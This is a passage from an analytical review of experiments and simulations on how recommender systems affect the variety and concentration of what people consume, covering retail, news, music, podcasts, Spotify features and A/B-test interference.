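Lee and Hosanagar measured sales across the shop's subcategories, such as speakers or a genre of film. Both kinds of recommendation made total purchases more concentrated, and the panel based on purchases had the larger effect. In the group shown that panel, the top subcategory accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% in the control group, and the top five accounted for 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. Lee and Hosanagar repeatedly drew smaller samples from the control group, so the difference in group size does not explain the result.

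They also analysed the shop's 16 departments separately. With the purchase-based panel, the Gini coefficient of purchases was higher than in the control group in 15 departments, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. With the view-based panel, it was higher in 12 and significantly so in four. When they counted individual products instead of subcategories, concentration rose significantly in every department. The department most relevant to music sold films, music and books together. Its Gini was 0.85 in the control group, 0.90 with the purchase-based panel and 0.85 with the view-based one.

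The retailer said it assigned 10% of visitors to each kind of recommendation, but one group has 10% more people than the other, a difference far too large to be chance. The panels appeared only after someone had opened a product page, so they can't have affected who was counted. Lee and Hosanagar do not explain the difference, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable.

### What the shop data show about individuals

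The results for individual diversity are much weaker. Lee and Hosanagar calculated a Gini coefficient for each buyer over all 963 subcategories, including those from which the person bought nothing. Someone who buys from only one subcategory scores 0.9990, and someone who buys equally from two scores 0.9979. The averages for all three groups were about 0.9984 and differed only in the fifth decimal place.

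Lee and Hosanagar conclude that recommendations had no consistent effect on the diversity of individual buyers' purchases. But most buyers bought a single item, which left hardly any variety to measure, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

For films, they report that individual purchases became more varied while total purchases became more concentrated. They say both changes were significant but do not give the size of either. They chose films, they say, because the genres are easy to understand, but only 993 people bought any, and perhaps 120 of them were in the purchase-based group, which is a small sample for inferring a general pattern.

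Purchases across subcategories provide further evidence that people explored more. In the control group, customers who bought from the top subcategory collectively bought from 43 others. In the group with purchase-based recommendations, such customers bought from 61 others. But the top subcategory also had a much larger share of purchases in that group, and more buyers would collectively cover more subcategories even if each person's range stayed the same.

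Lee and Hosanagar also argue that niche products lost only market share and sold more in absolute terms, but their own figures make this doubtful. The subcategories below the top quarter had 18.5% of purchases in the control group and 16.0% with purchase-based recommendations. Total purchases per visitor rose by only about 5%, so sales in these subcategories should have fallen by about 9%. The two analyses may cover different sets of subcategories, but Lee and Hosanagar do not reconcile them.

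The experiment is therefore good evidence that simple "also bought" recommendations can concentrate sales compared with no recommendations. It provides little evidence about whether each shopper's range grew or shrank, and Lee and Hosanagar did not directly measure how much shoppers differed from each other.

### An editor against an algorithm

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2020), in *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, compared personalised recommendations with human curation at a large German news site. An editor normally arranged the home page, which listed about 80 articles and looked the same to everyone. From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly assigned each visit to either the editor's version or one in which an algorithm chose the article in fourth place and the rest stayed in the editor's order.

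The algorithm used each reader's past reading and current trends to estimate which topic they were most likely to click on, then picked an article on that topic from those already on the page. The same reader could get different versions on different visits, so Claussen and colleagues could compare each reader's behavior across versions. Readers clicked on the fourth position about 4% more often when the algorithm filled it than when the editor did. The editor did better for readers with up to five earlier visits, and the algorithm's advantage stopped growing after about 50 visits.

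Claussen and colleagues measured individual diversity by calculating each reader's HHI across topics such as politics, sport and finance, separately for visits with and without the algorithm. With the algorithm, the HHI was 5% higher for clicks on the fourth position and 0.5% higher for clicks on the rest of the page, which the algorithm did not choose.

Both changes are small. The average HHI was about 0.75, equivalent to reading 1.33 topics equally. A 5% rise lowers that to 1.27 topics, and a 0.5% rise barely changes it.

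Selection may explain some of the increase, as it may in the podcast experiment, because a reader who clicks only once has an HHI of 1. If 4% more readers clicked on the fourth position, and the extra readers each clicked once, the average would rise from 0.75 to about 0.76, roughly a quarter of the observed increase. On the rest of the page, 1.5% more single-click readers would explain the whole effect. The evidence for narrowing in the fourth position is therefore fairly convincing, but the evidence that it spread to other reading is weak.

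However, there is other evidence of narrowing. People who had read a lot about politics before the experiment devoted a larger share of their reading to it when the algorithm was on. This means that people who had preferred sport or entertainment moved further towards those subjects.

This algorithm is likely to cause some narrowing because it picks the topic that a reader is most likely to click on, and Claussen and colleagues measure variety by topic. A recommender that ranked individual articles by quality or writing style might have had a different effect on the same measure.

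The researchers did not report how concentrated clicks were across articles or how much readers differed. Showing readers personalized articles instead of the same one would probably make them less alike, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The later published version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), estimates that the best combination of editor and algorithm would increase clicks by up to 13%.

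### Visible popularity in the Music Lab

The Music Lab experiments used music but tested the effect of seeing what is popular, not of personalised recommendations. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download a song for free after rating it. Most participants were recruited through a site for teenagers and young adults.

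Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent condition, in which they saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All songs started with no downloads, so the eight worlds were repeated runs from the same starting point.

They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a chart with the most downloaded songs at the top, while people in the independent condition saw a list in random order.

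In both versions, the Gini coefficient of downloads was higher in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, meaning that downloads were more unequally divided. The inequality was greater with the ranked chart than with the grid. The higher inequality is not an effect of small groups looking more concentrated, because Salganik and colleagues compared each world of about 700 people with random halves of the independent group of similar size.

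They also measured how unpredictable success was by comparing each song's share of downloads between worlds. If a song had 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another, the difference was four percentage points. They averaged these differences over every pair of worlds and all 48 songs, then compared the result with the average difference between random halves of the independent group. Success varied more between the worlds than between the halves, and more with the chart than with the grid. The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

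Fleder and Hosanagar's two-product model produces the same kind of unpredictability, since early luck can decide which product the recommender promotes. A follow-up experiment provides more direct evidence that apparent popularity can create real popularity. As *Leading the Herd astray* describes, researchers reversed the popularity rankings shown to participants in a similar music market, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. (*Leading the Herd astray* reports on 12,207 participants.)

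With the ranked chart, people in the eight worlds saw download counts and also found popular songs at the top of the page, so some of the extra inequality may come from position alone. The two versions also attracted different people, with 36% of participants female in the first and 74% in the second. The comparison between the grid and the chart is therefore less reliable than the randomised comparisons within each version.

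Salganik and colleagues did not report how varied each participant's choices were. In the second version of the experiment, people listened to an average of 3.5 songs if they saw the chart and 3.9 if they did not, but these counts do not show whether the songs were alike.

Visible popularity can also help niche products where tastes differ, according to work by Tucker and Zhang cited by Aridor and colleagues. This may be because the same number of downloads is a stronger sign of quality for a niche product. If a folk song has as many downloads as a pop song on a site where few people like folk, a folk fan can infer that it is unusually good. Most Music Lab participants came from one youth website and may have had fairly similar tastes, which would favour hits.

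### Changed minds are not the same as changed choices

Some experiments on filter bubbles measure political attitudes instead of the variety of what people consume. Barlacchi and colleagues describe two studies as reaching opposite conclusions: a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues, which found no short-term filter-bubble effect on attitudes, and 2020 work by Ribeiro and colleagues, which found that chains of recommendations increased exposure to extreme content. Both findings could be true, because exposure can change without changing anyone's opinions.

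An experiment that finds no change in attitudes is not evidence that recommendations leave listening or viewing as varied as before. Someone with firm political views could watch only videos they agree with for a month and keep the same views. A survey of attitudes would find no effect, even though the variety of what they watched had fallen sharply. One persuasive video could also change someone's mind without noticeably altering the variety of what they watch.

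### Comparing the experiments

The table puts these studies beside the podcast and Netflix experiments. All are randomised experiments except Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation.

| Study and medium | Comparator | Algorithm or treatment | Unit counted | Individual diversity | Difference between people | Catalogue concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar: simulated products | No recommendations | Collaborative filtering, standard or discounted | Products | Fell with standard, rose with discounted | Fell in an example of the standard version | Rose |
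| Lee and Hosanagar: general retail | No recommendations | "Also purchased" or "also viewed" | Subcategories and products | No clear change | Not directly measured | Rose |
| Claussen and colleagues: news | Editor's choice | Reader's likeliest topic | Topics | Fell | Not reported | Not reported |
| Salganik and colleagues: music downloads | Random order, no download counts | Visible popularity, not personalised | Songs | Not reported | Not reported | Rose |
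| Holtz and colleagues: podcasts | Popular podcasts by demographic group | Neural network using music listening | Categories for people, shows for the catalogue | Fell among those who streamed | Rose | Fell |
| Aridor and colleagues: films and television | Older version of the recommender | Twelve updates | Titles | More titles played, range of genres not reported | Not reported | Fell |

Differences between control groups can explain much of the disagreement about catalogue concentration. Concentration rose in the studies where the control group had no recommendations or popularity information, and fell where the control group had a popularity list or an older recommender.

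In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the same algorithm raised or lowered the concentration of sales depending on what it replaced. The standard version of collaborative filtering raised the Gini when customers previously had no recommendations, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.82 when it replaced a list of the five bestselling products. The bestseller list produced a higher Gini than either version of collaborative filtering. The Music Lab results make this more credible, because they show that displaying popularity can concentrate real people's choices too.

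This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the shop and podcast experiments differ in medium, algorithm and date as well as in comparator. The Netflix result needs a further explanation, because both of its groups had personalised recommendations.

Aridor and colleagues' model suggests that part of that explanation may be how well a recommender works with limited data. The shop's two recommenders offer some indirect support. Visitors viewed roughly 80 products for every one they bought, so the view-based system had far more data on less popular products, and it concentrated purchases less than the purchase-based system did. But Lee and Hosanagar suggest other reasons for the difference. Purchase-based recommendations may suit shoppers better, or shoppers may be more impressed by what others bought than by what others only viewed.

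### Why individual results still differ

The effect on individual diversity may also depend on what recommendations are compared with. An editor's selection or a list of popular podcasts usually covers several subjects, so replacing it with a person's likely favourites can narrow their choices. The shop's recommendations added products that people might not otherwise have seen, without replacing another selection.

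People also want different things from recommendations in different media. Lee and Hosanagar note that purchase-based recommendations tend to suggest products that go together, while view-based ones tend to suggest alternatives. Someone who buys a printer and then adds paper has bought from two subcategories, even if the recommendation was very predictable. In music, songs that the same people play are often similar, so following recommendations based on shared listening may add little genre variety.

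The effect also depends on how much customers want to buy the same things again. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave simulated customers a strong preference for products they had not bought recently, the discounted recommender reduced the Gini by 0.03 instead of raising it by 0.02. The standard version still raised it, but by 0.05 instead of 0.09. When customers strongly preferred repeat purchases, both versions raised it by only 0.02, because the customers mostly ignored the recommendations. Music listeners want both familiar songs and new ones, so the effect could vary even for the same person.

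Studies also disagree because some compare people with different recommendations at one time, while others follow the same people over time. In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, people who followed recommendations more often could end up with more varied consumption than people who followed them less. Yet individual diversity fell over time however often people followed recommendations. Following them more often mainly affected the initial variety of people's consumption, not how it changed later, so the decline is not clear evidence that recommendations caused narrowing. The model itself may also encourage repetition, because 40% of the options people consider when choosing for themselves come from what they have consumed most before.

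These differences leave much of the variation in results unexplained, because effects also varied widely within Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, where the shop, dates, comparator and algorithm were the same for every department. With purchase-based recommendations, the Gini coefficient of purchases rose from 0.57 to 0.72 for outdoor living products and did not change for clothing. Lee and Hosanagar found no significant relationship between a department's characteristics and the size of the effect. Some of the variation is probably chance, because even the busiest departments had only a few hundred buyers in each treatment group. With just 16 departments, Lee and Hosanagar could not determine what caused the rest.

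## Experiments that try to widen what people consume

The recommenders in the podcast, Netflix and shop experiments had other purposes, and any effect on variety was a by-product. Engineers can also change a recommender specifically to add variety. This can easily widen what listeners are shown, but they may ignore or skip the additions. In *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms*, Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) aimed to get Spotify listeners to play them.

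### Four ways to change a ranking

Suppose a service has to pick three songs for a listener whose past plays were two-thirds rock and one-third jazz. It has six candidates and has predicted how relevant each one is, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Song | Genre | Artist | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rock | Famous | 0.90 |
| B | Rock | Famous | 0.85 |
| C | Rock | Famous | 0.80 |
| D | Rock | Little known | 0.75 |
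| E | Jazz | Famous | 0.70 |
| F | Folk | Famous | 0.50 |

If the service uses relevance alone, it picks A, B and C, all rock songs by famous artists. Four common methods would change this selection.

**Re-ranking by similarity.** The service picks A, then subtracts from each other song's relevance its similarity to the most similar song already chosen. Say that two songs have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a genre and 0.1 if they don't. B drops to 0.05 and E only to 0.60, so E comes second. F then has 0.40 and B still has 0.05, so the shelf is A, E and F. The listener has never played folk, but the formula takes no account of that. (Real systems also give the similarity a weight, which sets how much relevance they will give up for variety.)

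**Calibration.** The service tries to match the listener's own mix of tastes. It gives each possible shelf a score:

score = (1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shelf's genre mix from the listener's, and λ sets its weight. A, B and E match the listener's mix exactly, so their divergence is 0. For A, E and F it is 0.46, and for an all-rock shelf it is infinite unless the engineers adjust the formula to handle missing genres. The service picks A, B and E. Calibration stops recommendations from being narrower than past listening, but someone who has only played rock still gets only rock.

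If the service boosts little-known artists by adding 0.2 to each one's relevance, D rises to 0.95 and the shelf becomes D, A and B. The shelf is still all rock, so this listener's range of genres hasn't changed. But if many people play D, total listening becomes less concentrated.

**Exploration** means occasionally showing something other than the service's top predictions, to learn how people respond. If the service picks the third item at random from D, E and F on one shelf in ten, F appears on one shelf in thirty. This barely changes variety by itself. Most of the widening would come later, if the listener plays F and the service starts to predict that they like folk.

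Recommenders choose songs in stages, and the stage at which engineers make a change also matters. If an early stage has removed all the jazz, re-ranking the remaining songs can't bring it back, and a later stage can undo variety that an earlier one added. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, therefore ran live tests of exploration, bias correction and re-ranking across the stages of a short-video platform with more than 100 million daily users.

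### Spotify's calibrated Home screen

Spotify uses calibration to decide how to divide its Home screen between music and podcasts. Most past listening on Spotify is music, so a recommender trained on that history can easily crowd out everything else. The usual remedy is to match the mix of content each person played over the last 90 days or so. But people's habits vary with the time of day, the day of the week and the device. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes this variation into account.

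The system has a fixed set of possible mixes. For each one, a neural network predicts how likely the person is to stream something from the screen at that moment, and the system calibrates the screen to the mix with the highest predicted likelihood. In 1.5% of cases, it explores by trying another mix. When the engineers drew the exploratory mixes at random, many were so far from people's tastes that the system mostly learned what people would ignore. It learned more from mixes close to the person's usual one, but such cautious exploration won't expose people to anything very unfamiliar.

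Feijer and colleagues report both offline estimates and a live test. The offline estimates reuse records of what people did with earlier screens, giving more weight to cases where the old screen resembled what the new system would have shown. By this method, the top shelf matched what people went on to stream 7.2% more often than with 90-day calibration, and 25.6% more often for podcasts. The live test also used 90-day calibration as its comparator:

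| Outcome in the live test | Change |
|---|---|
| Podcast recommendations that led to a stream, as a share of those shown | +36.6% |
| All recommendations that led to a stream, as a share of those shown | +3.93% |
| Users who started a stream from Home | +1.54% |
| Total minutes streamed on Spotify | +1.28% |

Spotify adopted the system in March 2025. Feijer and colleagues say it increased podcast consumption, but the largest figure in the table is a success rate, not a number of plays. A 36.6% higher success rate would leave the number of podcast plays unchanged if Home showed podcasts 27% less often. Feijer and colleagues don't report how many podcasts Home showed or how varied users' listening became.

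Some sessions may even have been less varied. If someone nearly always plays podcasts on weekday mornings, it makes sense for the system to fill the screen with podcasts then. The baseline was also an older form of calibration, so the test doesn't show the effect of using calibration rather than none.

### Electronic music for people who rarely play it

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, studied a much smaller group for longer. They recruited 110 Spotify users aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not listen to electronic music very often. They randomly assigned 55 to each of two groups, keeping the groups similar in their familiarity with the music and their attitudes to it.

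In the middle four weeks of the 12-week study, participants listened to a three-minute mix of four tracks every weekday. The high-diversity group heard a different genre of electronic music in each of the 20 sessions, while the low-diversity group always heard trance. In both groups, the four tracks in a mix were similar to each other, so the groups differed in variety from day to day, not within a session. Re-ranking by similarity instead varies the items within each shelf, but could produce much the same shelf every day.

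After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the high-diversity group did so, compared with 9 in the low-diversity group. The playlists' YouTube view counts differed more, with medians of 11.5 and 3.5. The high-diversity group seemed to like the music slightly less, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.10). Some of its members opened the playlists even after the mixes the group disliked most.

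Porcaro and colleagues excluded people who had missed too much and analysed the remaining 94 of the 110 participants, 45 from the high-diversity group and 49 from the low-diversity group. Their statistical tests compare the groups' totals for the 20 sessions, not the individual participants. A few people who opened playlists day after day could therefore account for much of the difference.

The results for attitudes are less clear. Porcaro and colleagues asked people how often they would be open to listening to an hour of electronic music. The share who answered once a fortnight or less fell from 26.7% to 14.3% in the high-diversity group and from 24.5% to 18.2% in the low-diversity group. Those percentages match falls from 12 people to 6 and from 12 to 8, so the groups differed by about two people. Some participants also didn't answer the final questionnaire, and they may have been the least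 interested. The study had no group that went without electronic music, so the decline common to both groups could come from hearing any of it, or just from answering the same questions six times.

The study was about attitudes and gives little evidence on whether people's ordinary listening widened. Porcaro and colleagues tried to collect everyone's Spotify plays, but technical problems left them with records from only 66 accounts. The participants with records played an average of 1,479 tracks over the 12 weeks, of which only 56 were electronic.

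### Podcasts that students said they wanted

Another approach is to ask people what they would like to hear. Yang, Sobolev and colleagues (2019) tried this with 105 undergraduates in New York in *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices*. Each student chose up to eight podcast topics they wanted to hear, then subscribed to up to ten shows from a ranked list. The list started with the most popular shows for half of the students and with the shows closest to their chosen topics for the rest.

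The students then used a podcast app for four weeks. Its home feed listed new episodes from shows they had subscribed to and, for some students, from five other shows that collaborative filtering had picked. Yang and colleagues paired each of the two lists with each of the two feeds, which made four groups of 25 to 29 students. Of these students, 99 finished the study and 89 answered a survey about how satisfied they were.

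The list based on students' topics raised the share of listening time they spent on those topics by 24.9%, even though it appeared only once, at the start. The mixed feed raised the share of time students spent on shows they hadn't subscribed to by 127.5%. Neither change significantly affected total listening time.

Exploration could still have a downside despite this result. The students received a $20 bonus if they used the app at least five days a week, so they had a reason to keep listening that ordinary users lack. With about 50 students on each side of a comparison, the study could also have missed a moderate loss.

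These figures also don't show that anyone's range of topics grew. A student who followed their stated intentions more closely may have played fewer topics than before, and a new show can be very similar to the old ones. Yang and colleagues did find that subscriptions were concentrated on a few shows when students chose from the popularity list and spread more widely when they chose from the topic-based one. During the four weeks in the app, however, neither the list nor the feed significantly affected how listening was spread across shows.

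The mixed feed made students more satisfied if they had started with the list based on their topics and less satisfied if they had started with the popularity list. One likely reason is that the collaborative filtering used their subscriptions. If a student had subscribed to famous shows because they were at the top of the list, the feed recommended related shows, whether or not they suited the student. Extra variety may please or annoy people depending on how well the recommender's data reflects their tastes, though each combination in the survey had only about 22 students.

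### Instructing the recommender

Spotify now lets some listeners say what they want in their own words. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes an earlier feature that lets them correct its record of their taste. For example, a parent who plays the theme song of the children's programme *Bluey* on repeat can stop those plays from affecting their recommendations.

The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026) reports that Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström announced a broader control called Taste Profile in March 2026. After a trial in New Zealand, it reached paying subscribers in the United States in September. According to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026), users see a summary of their interests and can type requests, such as more contemporary jazz or less of something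 they have grown tired of. The Home screen usually changes within a few hours. Requests guide the recommendations but cannot set rules such as "always show" or "never show". Spotify's *Just Say the Word* announces another new feature that lets people choose what to play by talking to the app.

These controls could help with a problem that calibration can't solve. A recommender that relies on past plays has no evidence that a rock fan wants to try jazz until the fan plays some, while a typed request provides that evidence immediately. But people can also use the controls to narrow their recommendations, by asking for less of whatever they don't already like. Spotify has announced these features but hasn't published how they affect the variety of what people listen to.

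Adventurous listeners may be more likely to write requests, so to measure the feature's effect, Spotify would have to offer it to a random group and compare everyone in that group, including those who never open it, with everyone who didn't get the offer. The average effect might be tiny. If 5% of the group used the feature and their effective number of genres rose by 10%, the group's average would rise by only about 0.5%.

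### Does variety cost engagement?

Holtz and colleagues describe an "engagement-diversity trade-off" for recommendations "optimized solely to drive consumption". Their podcast experiment changed how Spotify personalised a shelf, so it doesn't show what would happen if engineers deliberately added variety.

One experiment that favoured lesser-known content did reduce viewing. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues changed the recommender on one of the world's largest video-sharing platforms to favour less popular creators, in a test from 8 to 15 January 2021. According to Tat Chan, one of the researchers, users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more. The drop in viewing is more than three times the gain in hours that Netflix got from two months of improvements to its recommender. A test that measured only viewing would have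 missed the increase in uploads.

*Enhancing diversity in news recommendations increases click-through rates* (2026) reports a live test with the opposite result. The test compared three ways of diversifying recommendations, two of which re-ranked articles by how similar their texts were. The higher click rate contradicts the idea that added variety always reduces engagement, but it doesn't mean that readers clicked on a wider range of subjects.

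The worked ranking shows how both results are possible. Suppose the listener wants rock on two days out of three and jazz on the third, and plays only songs that suit the day. A shelf of A, B and C gets a play on two days out of three, while A, B and E get one every day. C suits the listener on more days than E, but only on days when A and B do too. A recommender that scores each song separately doesn't account for this overlap, so adding variety can raise engagement. Replacing C with the little-known rock song D doesn't help on jazz days, and it loses plays if D is less appealing than C.

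This suggests that how much engagement a service loses by adding variety depends on how it adds it and on how varied its recommendations already are. Better targeting can even raise engagement while spreading plays more widely, as the Netflix holdback showed.

### When people play the additions

Showing people a wider range of items widens what they consume only if the added items appeal to them. In their model of Netflix viewing, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a title to an average viewer triples the chance that they watch it. But if that chance was already tiny, nearly everyone will still ignore the title. This helps explain why random recommendations barely widened viewing in their simulations.

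Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, found a similar gap for articles in a randomised experiment with over 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat. The algorithm showed people less novel content than their friends' sharing did, yet they engaged with more of it. Aridor and colleagues cite *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption*, a field experiment by Chen, Chan and colleagues, for the related point that people may not want more varied recommendations.

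An automatic music queue starts unfamiliar songs whether or not the listener wants them. If a service counts every song that starts, a more varied queue will seem to widen consumption even when people skip all the added songs. A better test would count only songs that people play to the end or later choose for themselves.

### Why retention may respond differently

A short test records the cost of unfamiliar music at once but may miss most of the benefit. Suppose a listener skips 60% of unfamiliar songs and 10% of familiar ones. Every two unfamiliar songs that replace familiar ones then cost the service one completed play, so twenty of them cost ten. If one of the twenty becomes a favourite that the listener plays fifty times over the next year, the exchange may be worthwhile, but a one-week test will show mainly the losses. (Not all of the fifty plays are a gain, since some will replace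 plays of other songs.)

Retention could also improve without any rise in daily plays. Someone who is growing bored may listen as much as ever until they cancel, and a little more variety could keep them subscribed. Varied listeners do stay with Spotify longer, but that might only be because of the kind of people they are. Services still have a practical reason to rely on daily plays, since everyone produces them and few people cancel in any given week. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that their system learns from short-term engagement and plan to include longer-term satisfaction.

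### Is more variety better?

A reasonable objection to this line of work is that variety is not good in itself. A service could raise everyone's entropy by playing songs at random, but few people would want that. Someone who plays only Bach, and loves it, has no obvious problem for a recommender to fix. Pushing that person towards other music puts the engineers' idea of a good listener ahead of the listener's own.

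The main reply is that people can't choose music they have never come across, and that tastes develop partly through listening. In the electronic music study, people tended to give higher ratings to sessions whose music seemed more familiar. This doesn't prove that familiarity led to liking, because catchy music may simply seem familiar. But if familiarity does lead to liking, listeners are content with a narrow range partly because of what they have already heard, so their contentment isn't a good reason to show them nothing else. Similarly, Porcaro (2022) concludes from focus groups in *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience* that diverse recommendations can make people aware of the nuances of music they didn't know or had disliked.

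A service can judge variety partly by what listeners say they want, but stated intentions are an imperfect guide. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people rented documentaries that suited their self-image but were less likely to watch them than action films. A listener who asks Spotify for more contemporary jazz and then skips it may have lacked patience, or may never have wanted jazz very much.

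The reply justifies giving people a real chance to hear something different, but not continuing to push it on them if they don't like it. A fair test would add unfamiliar music for a while, stop, and see whether people keep choosing it. The electronic music study had the right timetable, with four weeks of observation after the daily mixes ended, but a convincing answer would need far more listeners and complete records of what they played.

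## From a short trial on some users to a whole platform over years

Most of the experiments so far compared two groups of users on the same service over a few days or weeks. The difference between those groups may not match the effect of giving everyone the same recommender for years. During a test, the two groups can affect each other through the data they produce. Over a longer period, people's tastes may change with what they hear, and musicians may change what they release.

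### When both groups train the same model

Suppose a music service tests a recommender that plays more new releases. The treatment group finishes some of them and skips others, so the service learns which ones people like. If both groups' recommenders train on the same log, the control group's recommender also starts to suggest the new releases people liked, and the control group no longer hears what it would have heard without the test. The treatment group also benefits from the control group's data, for instance on older songs, and would lose that benefit if everyone switched to the new recommender.

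Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Most of the team worked at Google, but it also included David Holtz, first author on the podcast study. A service wants to know how the outcome would differ if everyone had the new recommender instead of the old one, but a test that splits users between the two doesn't show what would happen in either case.

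In their model, each person's outcome is a base value that depends on which recommender they have, plus whatever that recommender adds by learning from other people's data. In an invented example, the outcome is the number of new releases a person plays in a month. The base value is 10 with the old recommender and 12 with the new one. Other people's data adds 2 if they all have the old recommender and 6 if they all have the new one, because the new one recommends more new releases. Both recommenders can learn equally well from either kind of data, and each group in the test contains half of the users.

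| Design | Old recommender | New recommender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same recommender | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Ordinary test with shared data | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Separate training data | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| Assignment by cluster, with a quarter of learning crossing between clusters | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5 |

In the ordinary test, both recommenders train on the same mixture of data, which adds 4 to each. The difference in learning therefore cancels out, and the test measures only a third of the true effect. If the new recommender had produced less useful data than the old one, the test would have made it look too good.

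Training each recommender only on its own group's data recovers part of the missing effect, but with an equal split each has half as much data. Unequal groups make the problem worse, since a control group of 5% might do badly just because its recommender had a twentieth of the data. A service can avoid that by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out. In Aridor and colleagues' model of Netflix, a recommender with less data recommends hits more often, so separating the data could itself make consumption more concentrated, which is a problem for studies of variety.

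Clustered assignment puts people with similar habits in one cluster and gives them all the same recommender, so most of the data that is useful to a recommender comes from its own users. Some still comes from other clusters, since folk fans, for example, also play some pop. The estimates are also less precise, because a few hundred clusters provide much less information than millions of people assigned separately.

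Brennan and colleagues also consider splitting the catalogue, so that each group can play only its own half of the items. This blocks more of the interference, but on a music service, listeners would lose about half of their favourite songs. The two groups would also have no songs in common, so nobody could tell whether they would have converged on the same hits. Another option is to switch the whole service back and forth between two recommenders. But people keep playing songs they discovered the week before, so each recommender's effects would carry over into the other's turn. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, describes completely isolating the two groups as often infeasible.

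To see how large the bias could be, Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items, with ten new items appearing in each of 100 periods. They compared a perfect recommender, a random one and two forms of collaborative filtering. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated how often people took up items by nearly a factor of ten, usually because one recommender was learning from data produced by the other's exploration. All three alternative designs reduced the error. In the main comparison, splitting the catalogue worked best and clustering worst, but the other two designs could add a new error in the opposite direction, which clustering did not.

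They also looked for the bias in a real test on a large, unnamed recommender. A quarter of it, split by country, got a version that promoted recently published content. People in control countries engaged more with recent content if their country's tastes had overlapped more with those of treated countries before the test. This is what we would expect if data from the treated countries had leaked into the shared model.

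Trends can also spread between similar countries without a recommender, which would produce the same pattern. But an ordinary trend should have spread to the treated countries too, and overlap made almost no difference among them. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous evidence. It does suggest that the bias exists outside simulations, but it doesn't show how large the bias usually is.

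### Why concentration is especially hard to test

Brennan and colleagues measured engagement, but interference probably matters even more for catalogue concentration. Whether a song becomes a hit depends on the whole audience, but a test changes what only some listeners hear.

Suppose 5% of listeners get a recommender that promotes rising songs. Each week they play one such song 20% more often than the average listener did the week before, while everyone else plays it as often as that average. After ten weeks, those listeners are still playing it only 20% more than everyone else, and the song's total plays have grown by about 1% a week. If everybody had the recommender, plays would grow by 20% a week and reach about six times their starting level in ten weeks. The trial would correctly show that the recommender favours the song, but it would miss this compounding.

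Interference can also hide a fall in concentration. If a new recommender finds an audience for an obscure singer, and the control group's recommender is trained on those plays, listening becomes less concentrated in both groups and the difference between them shrinks.

Even two perfectly isolated groups would provide only two histories of a market. In Fleder and Hosanagar's model, early luck can decide which product wins, so the same recommender could produce different hits, and different degrees of concentration, if the market started again. A bootstrap does not capture this uncertainty because it resamples people from one history, whose recommendations were all shaped by the same early luck. Measuring it requires several separate markets, like the eight worlds in the Music Lab.

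The podcast experiment largely avoided interference through training data because Spotify fixed each person's ten suggestions in advance. The Netflix test is more exposed to this interference. If the older recommender kept learning from the plays of everyone using the live version, it would have learned some of what those plays revealed about less famous titles, and the experiment would have understated how much the updates reduced the concentration of viewing.

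### Following the feedback loop in simulations

Researchers outside a platform can't run its recommender for years on separate populations, so they simulate the feedback loop. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt published an influential early example, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). They call the feedback loop's effect on the training data "algorithmic confounding".

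*T-RECS* (2021) describes a software tool for such simulations. Each simulated user repeatedly picks one item from a ranked list, knowing only roughly how much they will enjoy each item and paying more attention to those near the top. To isolate the effect of the loop, the simulation either trains each recommender once or keeps retraining it on users' new choices.

Chaney and colleagues found that confounding made users more alike than they would have been with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes, with no matching gain in how much they enjoyed the items. The result shows how far a feedback loop can fall short of that ideal, but not that people would be less alike without recommendations.

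Barlacchi and colleagues published a more realistic simulation in February 2026, based on records from Last.fm and Amazon. Each time a simulated user chooses an item, they follow a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. If they follow one, they pick from the recommender's top 20 items, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked. Otherwise they choose from a set made up of items popular across all users (40%), their own past favourites (40%) and items they have never tried (20%).

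The simulation covers 24 months and retrains the recommender at the end of each month. Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each combination five times.

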